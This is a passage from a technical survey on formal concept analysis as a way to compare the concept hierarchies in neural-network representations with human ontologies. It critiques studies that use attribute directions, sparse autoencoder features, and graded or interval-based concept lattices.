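| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75 | 56–68 | 61–70 | 53–57 |

The fitted directions recovered the crosses better than the simpler baseline did for every model and domain. A random baseline scored between 45 and 50. Scores were higher for physical domains than for abstract ones, and Xiong conjectures that attributes such as shape and habitat are easier for a model to encode than the situational attributes of events and ideas.

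Xiong also compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models did only slightly better on animals, plants and food, but much better on events and cognition. Xiong attributes this to larger models devoting more capacity to abstract structure. But the same pattern would appear if larger models matched GPT-4o more often on attributes that are open to interpretation.

These scores mean much more if Xiong evaluated each direction on new objects rather than the ones used to compute it. The paper mentions a training set but doesn't describe how Xiong divided the data. The split matters because, in a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points into any two groups, barring coincidences in how the points are arranged. Gemma 7B's embeddings have 3,072 dimensions and those of the other two models have 4,096. Both figures exceed the number of foods, events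 or cognition concepts, so some boundary would fit these objects perfectly even if their attributes were random.

The events domain has the lowest scores, which is some evidence against pure memorization, because it has the fewest objects and should be the easiest to memorize. A control with shuffled labels would be more convincing. If directions fitted to shuffled labels scored near 50 on new objects, the true labels would have to correspond to something in the embeddings.

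*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows why such controls are useful. It examines earlier claims that concepts related by is-a have perpendicular directions and that categories form polytopes (solid shapes with flat faces). It argues, from theory and experiments, that both claims are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and that the patterns appear even where they should not.

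Even a test on new objects could be too easy if the objects were split at random. WordNet lists many breeds of dog, so a direction fitted to beagles and spaniels would probably also classify terriers correctly. A harder test would be to leave out a whole branch, such as all dogs, and check whether directions fitted to other animals still gave the right answers.

The experiments support the claim that information about the attributes is present in the embeddings, but they don't test whether the model uses it. Xiong adopts a definition under which moving an activation along an attribute's direction should make that attribute more likely without affecting unrelated ones, but none of the experiments moves an activation.

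### Predicting is-a links

The second experiment is closer to a comparison of ontologies, because WordNet's editors, rather than GPT-4o, supplied the correct answers. Xiong describes each concept by a profile π, which lists its score on every attribute, and measures how far concept A falls under concept B:

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

Both sums run over all attributes m. The result is an average of how clearly A has each attribute, weighted by how strongly B has it. Suppose there are only two attributes, feathers and swimming. If "bird" scores (2, −2) and "penguin" scores (3, 3), the inclusion of penguins in birds is 0.95 and the inclusion of birds in penguins is 0.50. The formula gets the direction right because swimming has little weight in the test for being a bird.

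However, Xiong first scales every profile to length 1. In a profile with 100 attributes, a typical score is then only about 0.1 in size, which pushes all the inclusions toward 0.5. For example, a concept whose profile has 50 scores of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1 has an inclusion of 0.502 in itself and 0.498 in a concept with the exact opposite profile. Such numbers can still rank pairs sensibly, but they aren't degrees of inclusion in any ordinary sense, and the results depend heavily on the cutoff between yes and no.

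The paper does not give the cutoff or describe the false pairs that the method had to distinguish from the true ones. It's much easier to reject "a dog is a trout" than "a canine is a dog", so depending on the false pairs, the same F1 score could mean that the method detects only rough similarity or that it can identify which concept is broader.

The best result was 77.1, for Llama on animals. Xiong reports that the fitted directions consistently did better than the averages. The one exception is Mistral on plants, where the averages scored 60.5 and the fitted directions 57.1.

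WordNet is also an awkward target for a method based on attributes, because the objects in these tables include broad concepts such as "bird". If GPT-4o marks "bird" as able to fly and "penguin" as unable to, the attributes don't place penguins under birds, but WordNet does. In that case, no model could match both references perfectly.

WordNet's animal hierarchy is also almost a tree. Xiong counts 7,473 links between animal concepts, only 132 more than there would be if every concept except the top one had exactly one parent. The hierarchy therefore barely tests whether a method can handle concepts with several parents. Although the paper calls this a test for lattice geometry, no experiment computes the formal concepts of the model's table and compares them with those of the reference table.

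Word co-occurrence could also explain, more simply, why is-a relations would be visible in embeddings. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" co-occurs more often with "plant" than with "organism".

They then consider word2vec, an older method that computes embeddings from co-occurrence statistics. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy and falls as distance grows, the main directions of variation in the embeddings split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In their example, the first direction doesn't distinguish the branches, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find this pattern in word2vec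 embeddings and, to a surprising extent, in Gemma 2B, a small language model.

Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry doesn't require a hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model. Their paper doesn't mention concept lattices, but it suggests using word2vec embeddings as a baseline for Xiong's experiment. If they predicted is-a links about as well as Llama's, the result would be weak evidence about language models in particular. Llama could still have the concepts, since it could have learned them from co-occurrence, much as Xiong and Staab propose for BERT.

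### Combining concepts

In the last experiment, Xiong looks for the meet and join of two concepts. The graded formulas for meet and join are swapped, as the worked example with "flier" and "egg-layer" showed.

The paper's own examples also look more like lists of similar things than like meets. A meet has to fall under both concepts. For "dog" and "wolf", the terms closest to the meet include "hound", "terrier", "beagle" and "spaniel", but a beagle isn't a wolf. For "carrot" and "parsnip", the list includes "radish" and "turnip", which are neither. For "eagle" and "falcon", it includes "bird of prey", which is broader than both.

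The joins are more convincing, since "predator", "animal" and "canine" cover both dogs and wolves. But the join of "sparrow" and "robin" includes "beak", "chirp" and "nest", which are associated with birds but aren't categories that sparrows belong to. It's also puzzling that the reversed formulas produced broad terms for joins and narrow terms for meets, when they should do the opposite.

Xiong tested this quantitatively by sampling 200 pairs of concepts in each domain and measuring how highly the method ranked the correct meet and join. It did better than the random and averaging baselines in every domain. Every pair had to share at least one narrower concept and one broader one. In a tree, though, two concepts share a narrower concept only if one falls under the other, as "dog" falls under "canine". Their meet is then just "dog" and their join is "canine". Since WordNet is nearly a tree,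 most of the sampled pairs were probably like this unless Xiong deliberately excluded them. A method could do well on such pairs without combining the two concepts.

### Training a network on a human lattice

One can train a model to have human concepts in known places instead of searching for them after training. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, by Vemuri and colleagues, does this for image classifiers. It builds on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable attributes, such as "orange legs", and then use them to choose a class, such as "duck". Most such models predict all their attributes in one layer near the end.

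Vemuri and colleagues make a table with classes as objects, compute its concept lattice, and use different levels of the lattice to train different depths of the network. To match levels to depths, they group images by their activations at each depth and calculate the average number of classes per group. Groups at early depths mix many classes, so they match those depths to general concepts, which have large extents. Each stage then narrows down the candidate classes. For example, a stage that detects whiskers and fur might leave cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and a later stage that detects domestication would leave cats and dogs.

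On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose to 91.9%, from 88.3% for a standard concept bottleneck model. The lattice isn't responsible for all of this gain. When Vemuri and colleagues had GPT-4 arrange the same attributes into a hierarchy, the resulting network reached 91.5% and did slightly better than the lattice-based one on their other two datasets.

They found a larger difference when they switched off 1% of the attributes at random. On ImageNet100, accuracy fell to 60.6% with the lattice but only to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They interpret the small drop with GPT-4's hierarchy as a sign of leakage, meaning that information about the class gets through without depending on the attributes as people understand them. But accuracy with the lattice fell by less than one percentage point on AwA2, a set of animal photographs and the only one of the three datasets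 whose attributes came from human experts. If they are right about what a small drop means, the lattice doesn't reliably prevent leakage.

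## Using a network's own units as attributes

Every column in the tables so far has been a word or phrase that people chose, so anyone can describe any concept in the resulting lattices by listing its columns. But objects with identical rows fall under the same concepts. Suppose a model divides sparrows into two groups by a property that people have never noticed. In a table with columns for flying, swimming, feathers and eggs, every sparrow has the same row, so the lattice can't separate the two groups, however many sparrows we add.

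To find concepts that people lack, researchers can take the columns from the network itself. Each column stands for a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, and an object gets a cross if it activates that unit strongly enough. Before today's language models existed, *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) applied the method to the responses of biological neurons. In such a table, a row can stand for a picture shown to an animal and a column for one of its neurons.

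The drawback is that the columns have no names, so someone has to work out what the lattice's concepts mean.

### Neurons as columns

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, build two tables from the last hidden layer of an image classifier, just before the output. The **object view** has a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and its cells contain the activations. The **class view** has the same columns but a row for each class, and its cells contain the weights that connect the neurons to that class's output. The network's score for image g and class c combines the two rows:

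score(g, c) = O(g) · W(c) + b_c

Here O(g) is the image's row, W(c) is the class's row, and b_c is a constant called the bias. Both rows are points in the same space, so we can also classify an image by finding the nearest class. Hirth and Hanika tried this on 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They measured fidelity, the share of 100,000 test images for which the nearest class was the one the network chose. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, fidelity was 0.999 for ResNet152V2 and at least 0.88 for every other network except MobileNetV1, where it was 0.575.

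The high fidelities are not very surprising, because the nearest-row rule is close to the network's own. The squared distance between an image's row O and a class's row W is |O|² + |W|² − 2 O · W. For a given image, |O|² is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest value of O · W − |W|²/2. The network's own score is the same except that it has a bias in place of −|W|²/2. MobileNetV1's low fidelity may be better explained by its weights and biases, which are the most widely spread of all 24 networks, since the two rules differ only in those terms. Hirth and Hanika attribute it to the network's compact design, but DenseNet121 has the same number of neurons in its last hidden layer and a fidelity of 0.978.

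A concept lattice needs crosses rather than numbers, so Hirth and Hanika apply a threshold. Each neuron gets two columns, one for values above the threshold and one for the rest. They found that a threshold of zero usually worked best, but the results depended heavily on the network's activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a threshold at zero separates inactive neurons from active ones but ignores how active they are. Of the 16 ImageNet networks that use ReLU, 12 had a fidelity below 0.04 after thresholding, including ResNet152V2 at 0.000. The other eight networks use Swish, which allows small negative values, and they kept a fidelity of 0.76 to 0.96.

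To study this more systematically, Hirth and Hanika trained small networks on Fruits-360, a set of photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They varied the activation function and used between 16 and 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. Before thresholding, fidelity was above 98% in every setting. Afterward it was:

| Activation function | Fidelity after thresholding |
|---|---|
| Tanh | 94–98% |
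| ReLU | 80–90% |
| Swish | 77–90% |
| None (linear) | 56–82% |

Tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1, and in these networks it separated positive and negative values most clearly. The linear networks also had about half of their values on each side of zero but did worst, so an even split isn't enough. Hirth and Hanika recommend tanh, but their advice doesn't help someone studying an existing model.

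Thresholding can also merge classes. In one network with 16 neurons, cherries and plums had identical rows in the thresholded class view, as did two kinds of apple in another network, although their weights still differed. If two human concepts coincide in a model's lattice, the cause may be the threshold rather than the model.

Two networks usually have different neurons, so instead of comparing their tables column by column, Hirth and Hanika compare the distances between points. To compute the **Gromov–Wasserstein distance**, a program searches for a way to match the two networks' points so that pairs close together in one are also close together in the other. The order of the neurons makes no difference. Among the 24 ImageNet networks, those with similar architectures were often grouped together, and the groups were finer in the class view than in the object view. However, as when comparing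 lattices without labels, the matching could pair cats in one network with trucks in another.

To interpret the fruit networks' neurons, Hirth and Hanika compared them with shapes, colors and biological classifications from Wikipedia. One rule they found was that if three particular neurons are at or below zero, the fruit is orange, with a confidence of about 54%.

Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, uses a table with three dimensions instead of two to turn a small ReLU network into logical formulas. The formulas combine attributes that people supplied. The network needs an input for every combination of these attributes, so 20 attributes would require over a million inputs.

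### What a set of features can separate

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason to use SAE features as columns instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as a set of inputs, such as all photographs of a tench (a kind of fish). A set of features **separates** this concept if all the tench photographs, and no other inputs, activate every feature in the set.

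In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, as with Xiong's half-spaces. Whether such features can separate a concept depends on its **convex hull**, which consists of the concept's points and everything between them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For a finite set of inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove two conditions:

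- One feature can separate the concept exactly when its convex hull doesn't overlap the convex hull of the other inputs.
- Several features together can separate it exactly when its convex hull contains none of the other inputs.

For example, suppose that all inputs lie on a line and each feature is active on one side of a cut. If the concept consists of the points 4 and 5, and the other inputs are at 1, 2 and 8, no single feature can separate the concept, because there are other inputs on both sides. Two features can, if one is active above 3 and the other is active below 7. If the concept instead consists of the points 2 and 8, and another input is at 5, no number of features can separate it, because any feature that is active at 2 and 8 is also active at 5.

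The general proof uses the same idea. If a half-space contains a set of points, it also contains every point between them, and the same is true of an intersection of half-spaces. Conversely, for any input outside the concept's hull, some half-space contains the hull but not that input, so one feature per excluded input is always enough.

Each concept in the lattice is defined by requiring several features at once, not by accepting any one of them. This means a human concept that consists of two clusters with something else in between can't appear in the lattice of a ReLU SAE, however large the SAE is.

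Separation concerns only the inputs in the data. A region might exclude every input outside the concept and still contain large empty areas where new inputs could appear. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ask how tightly features can enclose a concept. If the concept fills a smooth, rounded region in r dimensions, m suitable features can reduce the error to a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many features in three dimensions and 16 times as many in nine.

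All of these results concern features that could exist. They don't show that training finds them.

### The closure test

The closure of a human concept shows how precisely a particular SAE's features can pick out that concept. It is the set of all inputs that activate every feature the concept's examples share, and it is the smallest set containing those examples that the features can define. If the closure contains only the concept's examples, the features represent the concept exactly.

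Here is a small invented example with three features:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | × | × | |
| sparrow | × | × | × |
| airplane | × | × | |
| bat | × | | × |

The two birds share F1 and F2. The airplane also activates both, so the smallest formal concept containing the birds includes the airplane, and no combination of these features can pick out the birds alone. Only the sparrow and the bat activate both F1 and F3, so they form a formal concept, whether or not people have a word for it.

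The test is too strict for real data because it excludes any feature that is inactive on even one example. If a feature had an independent 99.9% chance of being active on each of 6,000 examples, the chance that it was active on all of them would be about 0.2%. When no features remain, the region is the set of all inputs.

Zhang and colleagues relax the test by accepting features that cover at least 70% of the concept, but combining such features can exclude too many of the concept's members. For example, if a concept has five members and two features each cover four but miss different ones, only three members activate both features, so the region no longer contains the whole concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the smallest feature that meets the 70% threshold.

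They applied these versions of the test to three datasets. Imagenette contains photographs in ten classes, and the Yelp data contains sentences from reviews with one to five stars. In the third, the objects are tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and the concepts are the tokens' first letters. "Top-K" SAEs keep only the K highest-scoring features for each input. The table gives percentages of concepts, averaged over many SAEs. A region holds a concept if it contains at least 70% of it, and is "distinct" if it holds that concept and no others.

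| Data | SAE type | No usable feature | Overlap loses the concept | Overlap is distinct | Smallest feature is distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Top-K | 49 | 38 | 14 | 26 |
| Imagenette | ReLU | 39 | 59 | 2 | 22 |
| Yelp | Top-K | 38 | 44 | 3 | 10 |
| Yelp | ReLU | 56 | 43 | 1 | 16 |
| First letters | Top-K | 4 | 84 | 5 | 59 |
| First letters | ReLU | 0 | 99 | 0 | 62 |

These averages include SAEs that were probably far too sparse or too dense, so a well-chosen SAE should do better. But the overlap, the version closest to ordinary formal concept analysis, almost never worked.

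### Recognizing fish and bad reviews

The F1 score is a less strict measure that gives credit for partial matches. Zhang and colleagues ranked the features by how well each matched a concept, then required the best two, the best three and so on to be active together. In one ReLU SAE, the F1 score for tench rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.541 with one feature to 0.590 with three. In a synthetic dataset designed to illustrate the theory, the score for a concept surrounded by others rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven.

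With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 image and review concepts got their best score from several features. But when Top-K SAEs were also allowed, 12 of the 15 did best with a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature is active only when its value is among the K largest, so the region where it is active depends on the other features and need not be convex. It can therefore match concepts that a single ReLU feature can't.

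The features also lost information. A linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on Imagenette, compared with 0.897 for the best combinations of Top-K features and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on correct labels supplied by people and scored on its own training data. Even so, a concept that is missing from a lattice of SAE features may still be easy to find in the model.

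In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every tench from the SAE's training data. A single Top-K feature had previously recognized tench with an F1 score of 0.98. After the removal, the best combination of features still reached 0.80. The SAE had no feature dedicated to tench, but the overlap of features learned from other classes roughly matched the tench images. This is encouraging for finding unfamiliar concepts, although tench was also the easiest class to separate from the rest.

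An is-a link in a lattice can result from where clusters happen to lie. In an experiment with synthetic data, the concepts were partly overlapping clusters of points, and none was a kind of any other. The lattice still showed a hierarchy because the regions around inner clusters tended to cover their outer neighbors. They covered 92–95% of those neighbors on average, while the regions around outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbors.

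### First letters in a language model

The first letter of a word is a useful test case because nobody disputes the right answer. A simple classifier can identify a token's first letter from Gemma's activations 95.8% of the time, so the activations contain that information. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same information in 36 SAEs.

A feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. More often, the smallest feature that covered a letter also covered many other tokens. The feature for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Such features seem to stand for something like "this letter near the start". As the table shows, about 60% of the letters had a feature that distinguished them from the other letters, so a comparison that checked only for confusion between letters would have missed the mismatch.

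The researchers then mapped 1,628 human concepts to features, including longer prefixes and lists of words such as weekdays. These concepts contain many is-a links. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Only 0.8% of 58,104 such links appeared as a smaller feature inside a larger one. For 39% of the links, both concepts mapped to the same feature or to features that covered nearly the same tokens. For 29%, neither feature contained the other, and for 30%, the broader concept had no usable feature.

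Some of these failures can be explained if features mean "this letter near the start", because "tw" then belongs under both "t" and "w". In one SAE, the feature for "w" was smaller than the one for "t", so "tw" ended up under "w". Links also broke for word meanings. Lists such as weekdays had their own features, but in 60% of the links from a list to its broader group, such as time, neither feature contained the other. For random subsets of the same size, this happened only 13% of the time.

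Starting from the features works better. Zhang and colleagues paired each feature with the smallest broader feature that was also active on at least 70% of its tokens. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were both paired with one for news media. Of the pairs they tested, 70% were is-a links when the broader feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, but only 3% were when it was active on more than 10%. Most features were paired with one of these very broad features, so most of the order among features doesn't reflect is-a links.

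### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known properties of SAEs make these lattices harder to read. The first is **feature splitting**, in which a larger SAE often has several narrow features where a small one has a single broad feature. If we split the feathers column in the earlier table of four animals into one column for sparrow feathers and one for penguin feathers, the only attribute the sparrow and the penguin still share is laying eggs, and the salmon has that too. The concept "bird" disappears from the lattice, although the two new columns together contain all the information in the old one.

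When a larger SAE splits a region into fragments, taking their join doesn't recover the original region. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the region that a small SAE used for a letter and looked for its fragments in an SAE with 16 times as many features. A typical letter had 579 fragments that together covered about three-quarters of the original region. But the smallest feature containing nearly all of the fragments was, on average, 11 times as large as the fragments combined.

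The other tendency is **absorption**, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature is active. SAE training limits the number of active features. When a feature for "st" is active, a separate feature for "s" adds little, so leaving it off saves an activation. In the animal table, absorption would remove the penguin's cross for laying eggs because the penguin has a feature of its own. Birds would then no longer fall under egg-layers, and the rule feathers → eggs would fail.

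Zhang and colleagues found that absorption often produces two overlapping concepts in the lattice rather than a general concept with a piece missing. In one SAE, the feature for tokens starting with "s" missed 682 test tokens, and a single feature for "st" absorbed 306 of them. But only 56% of the "st" feature's tokens started with "s", and the rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController". Neither feature contained the other, so their concepts overlapped. The same was true of almost all of the 7,067 absorbing features they examined.

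The amount of absorption depends on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. In the largest Top-K SAEs, when a specific feature was active, the general feature for its letter was also active 41% of the time with 40 active features per token, 91% with 160, and 99% with 640. At 640, however, the general feature was so broad that it covered at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The language model was the same each time, so a lattice of SAE features describes the model and the SAE together. Anyone who compares such a lattice with a human one should check whether the result holds with a different SAE.

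### Do features form hierarchies?

Some researchers have tried to design SAEs whose features form better hierarchies. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image embeddings from three models. For all but one type, they linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was active at least 90% of the time when the specific one was, giving more weight to strong activations. Each link is an approximate implication between two columns, but they did not compute concept lattices.

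They then measured whether general features responded to more varied images than specific ones, and whether features with the same parent were similar. They also measured whether the activations fit the hierarchy. For example, when the "tennis serve" feature responds strongly, the "tennis" feature usually should too. As a check, they applied the first measure to ImageNet's own hierarchy of classes, and it gave the expected answer for 94% of links.

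For embeddings from the image model CLIP, an ordinary Top-K SAE placed about a third of its 6,144 features in a hierarchy, and the links mostly made sense. But the hierarchy was shallow, with only about 80 features at the third level or below. Another SAE design, trained to reconstruct each embedding several times with a different number of active features each time, had over 1,100 features at those levels.

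Another SAE design has a built-in hierarchy, with 361 general features and 16 specific features under each. Its activations were consistent, but the specific features often had no clear meaning. For instance, some of the features under one for kitchens and living rooms had no apparent connection to either. Building a hierarchy into an SAE evidently doesn't ensure that its features form a hierarchy of concepts.

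Grandien and colleagues also identified a milder form of absorption, in which a general feature stays active but weakens as the specific feature strengthens. Every type of SAE for which they could build a hierarchy had many groups of features that behaved this way. This would not affect a table that uses zero as its threshold, but with a higher threshold the general feature could lose its cross where the specific concept is clearest.

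Even sensible links are not always is-a links. In the best hierarchy, a feature for birds included angels, probably because of their wings, and a feature for chickens included eggs. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for more than one of them. Grandien and colleagues accept looser relations, such as the one between tennis and a tennis racket, as part of a good hierarchy, but these would be errors in a comparison of ontologies because a racket isn't a kind of tennis.

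### Concepts without a name

If a formal concept in the model's lattice matches no human concept, it might be one that people lack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such concepts are natural candidates for new words. They mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats and cars. The researcher Nick Cammarata interprets this neuron, which looks like a confused mixture, as a detector for a shape that cats and cars share. On this view, the neuron has a single meaning that people have no word for.

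It's hard to tell such cases from noise. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues showed a language model 30 tokens that activated it and 30 that didn't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words that separated them. They then tested the rule on new tokens. Of 150 randomly chosen features, 79% received a rule, but only 26% had one that worked reasonably well. The remaining features could represent unfamiliar concepts, accidental mixtures, or ordinary concepts that the language model failed to recognize. An SAE trained on the activations of an untrained network would be a useful control, since it would also produce features that are equally hard to describe, but those features wouldn't represent concepts.

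Combinations of features were sometimes clearer. The researchers took 120 pairs of features that were active together unusually often and looked at the tokens that activated both. A short rule described these tokens well for 37 of the pairs. In seven of the 37, a language model identified nothing in common between the two features, yet their overlap was clear. For example, one feature covered forms of "add", another covered verbs for arranging and sorting, and the overlap consisted of verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete".

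The lattice contained a concept that neither feature represented alone, but people almost certainly have that concept already, since it has a short description in English. Accepting only concepts with short descriptions will exclude the most unfamiliar ones. To recognize those, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether people who study the examples can learn to sort new ones correctly.

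## Noisy and graded tables

Whether a table's columns are human attributes or SAE features, the threshold that turns a model's scores into crosses can treat 0.51 and 0.99 alike. These invented scores give the earlier animal table at a threshold of 0.5:

| | flies | swims | feathers | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| penguin | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| bat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
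| salmon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes only the cross for the penguin's feathers. The penguin then has the same row as the salmon, so "bird" and "penguin" both disappear from the lattice, leaving six concepts. A wrong cell can also create concepts. If the penguin lost its cross for eggs instead, the lattice would grow from eight concepts to nine.

The number of concepts can grow much more in larger tables. A table with ten objects, ten attributes and a cross in every cell has one concept. If each object loses one cross, each in a different column, every set of objects becomes an extent and the table has 1,024 concepts. Kuznetsov and Makhalova warn in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (2016) that even a little noise can make the number of concepts explode.

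### Noise or a matter of degree

An intermediate score can come from measurement error, but it can also be accurate. People hesitate over whether a hen flies, so 0.5 might be the right score.

To help tell noise from real differences of degree, researchers can repeat the measurement with reworded prompts or estimate the attribute direction again from different examples. If the hen's score for flying jumps between 0.1 and 0.9, most of the variation is noise, and averaging will reduce it. If the score stays near 0.5, the model may represent flying as a matter of degree. The direction could also be wrong in the same way every time, which repetition can't reveal.

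Human judgments need the same care. If half of a group says that hens fly, each person might be unsure, or the group might be split into two camps that are each certain of their answer. The category is graded for individual people only in the first case.

### Sweeping the threshold

One remedy is to compute the lattice at many thresholds and keep the concepts that appear over a wide range. In the table of scores, the extent {penguin, salmon} appears at every threshold from just above 0.1 to 0.9. The extent {sparrow, penguin} appears from just above 0.1 to 0.6, and {sparrow, bat} only from just above 0.4 to 0.8. When a single attribute defines a concept, this range runs from the highest score on that attribute outside the concept to the lowest score inside it.

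Following a concept from one threshold to the next is harder when its extent or intent changes. *Projective metric geometry of tropical nuclei* (2026), a mathematics paper, describes two ways to do it when lowering the threshold adds crosses: closing the old extent in the new table, or closing the old intent there. Suppose only the penguin and the salmon count as swimmers at a high threshold, and only the salmon counts as laying eggs. A lower threshold adds the penguin's cross for eggs and a dolphin's cross for swimming. For the concept of swimmers, closing the old extent gives the swimmers that lay eggs, which are still the penguin and the salmon. Closing the old intent gives all the swimmers, including the dolphin. The paper proves that the first result always lies below the second or equals it. When they differ, someone has to decide which one continues the old concept.

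Using every threshold requires one lattice for each distinct table, and there can be as many tables as there are different scores. In practice, researchers would probably choose a few dozen thresholds. The scores also need to be comparable across columns. Xiong's model has a natural scale, the probability that an object has an attribute. Requiring a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises every attribute's threshold by about 2.2/α, where α is the steepness of the probability curve. Xiong doesn't track which concepts remain as the required probability changes.

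Sweeping the threshold is a good way to find out how much depends on it, but using the sweep to filter concepts favors those with sharp boundaries. A category whose membership falls off gradually will persist over only a short range of thresholds, even if people and the model agree on every score.

### Graded membership

Fuzzy concept analysis keeps the scores as degrees of truth. Radim Belohlavek developed much of its theory, including in a 2004 paper called *Concept lattices and order in fuzzy logic*. An object can belong to a concept to degree 0.7, and an attribute can belong to its intent to degree 0.4. The derivation operators become:

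A′(m) = the minimum over all objects g of (A(g) → I(g, m))

B′(g) = the minimum over all attributes m of (B(m) → I(g, m))

Here A(g) is the degree to which g belongs to A, B(m) is the degree to which m belongs to B, and I(g, m) is the score in the table. The arrow gives the degree to which an "if–then" statement is true. A common choice, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is a → b = min(1, 1 − a + b). The statement is fully true if b is at least as large as a. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between a and b. If every degree is 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary operators.

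To find the graded closure of {sparrow, penguin}, we start with both birds at degree 1. For each attribute, their shared degree is the lower of their two scores, which gives 0.4 for flying, 0.1 for swimming, 0.6 for feathers and 0.8 for eggs. Then we check how well each animal meets these requirements. Both birds meet them fully. The salmon falls short by 0.3 on flying and 0.5 on feathers, so it belongs to the closure with degree 0.5. The bat falls short by 0.7 on eggs, so it belongs with degree 0.3.

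It seems wrong to call a salmon half a bird, and the degree depends heavily on which rule defines the arrow. Another standard rule, named after Kurt Gödel, sets a → b to b whenever b is smaller than a. Under this rule, the salmon and the bat each belong to the bird concept to degree 0.1. A comparison of graded lattices should therefore use the same rule for the human table and the model's table, and check whether the result holds under another rule.

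In most of the theory, degrees come from a lattice of truth values and don't have to be numbers. *Formal Concepts and Residuation on Multilattices* (2020) extends the method to a more general kind of order. More degrees mean more possible concepts. Four yes-or-no attributes have 16 possible intents, while four attributes with eleven degrees each have 14,641. Belohlavek and colleagues have worked on reducing the resulting concept lattices by grouping concepts that are similar to at least a chosen degree.

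Fuzzy concept analysis suits categories that people treat as graded, as long as the degrees have a clear meaning. It doesn't remove noise, because a wrong score of 0.3 enters the calculation just like a correct one. The papers on language models don't use it fully. *From Tokens to Lattices* treats each row of BERT's scaled probabilities as an embedding of the object, but builds its lattice from crosses. Xiong defines graded inclusion between concepts, but applies the derivation operators only after thresholding.

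### Intervals instead of thresholds

A pattern structure describes each object by something other than a set of crosses, such as a list of intervals. The idea goes back to a 2001 paper by Ganter and Kuznetsov, according to *Revisiting Numerical Pattern Mining with Formal Concept Analysis* (2011). All it requires is an operation ⊓ that turns two descriptions into the description of what they have in common. For intervals, *Revisiting Pattern Structure Projections* (2015) gives the operation as:

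[a, b] ⊓ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)]

Combining two intervals gives the smallest interval that contains both. To close a set of objects, we combine their intervals for each attribute and then add every object whose scores fit inside all the combined intervals.

For the sparrow and the penguin, the combined intervals are 0.4–0.9 for flying, 0.1–0.9 for swimming, 0.6–0.9 for feathers and exactly 0.8 for eggs. Neither the bat nor the salmon has values within all four intervals, so the two birds form a concept without anyone choosing a threshold. The intervals for the sparrow and the salmon also contain the penguin's values, so the closure is the three egg-layers, as before.

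The drawback is that far more sets are closed. In this table, 14 of the 16 possible sets of animals are, compared with eight in the table of crosses. One is {penguin, bat}, whose flying scores lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Another is {bat, salmon}, partly because both have a feathers score of exactly 0.1. Unlike empty cells in a table of crosses, low scores count as shared information here. Even so, *Revisiting Numerical Pattern Mining* found it more efficient to search for intervals directly than to convert numbers into many yes-or-no columns first.

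*Fast Generation of Best Interval Patterns for Nonmonotonic Constraints* (2015) interprets an interval as uncertainty about a value, so the method suits repeated measurements of a model. For example, an interval could keep the variation between Xiong and Staab's three sentence patterns, whereas pooling discards it. But a single bad measurement can widen an interval so much that the concept includes unrelated objects.

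Researchers first used interval pattern structures to analyze gene expression. *Knowledge extraction, modeling and formalization* (2018) describes them for a study of EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. EEG data still differs from the activations of an artificial network, although both come as tables of numbers.

### Stability

Stability starts from a finished lattice of crosses and measures how much each concept depends on particular objects. Kuznetsov introduced it around 1990. For a concept with extent A and intent B, the formula is:

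Stab(A, B) = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|

Equivalently, if we keep or drop each object in the extent by tossing a coin, stability is the probability that the remaining objects still share exactly the attributes in B.

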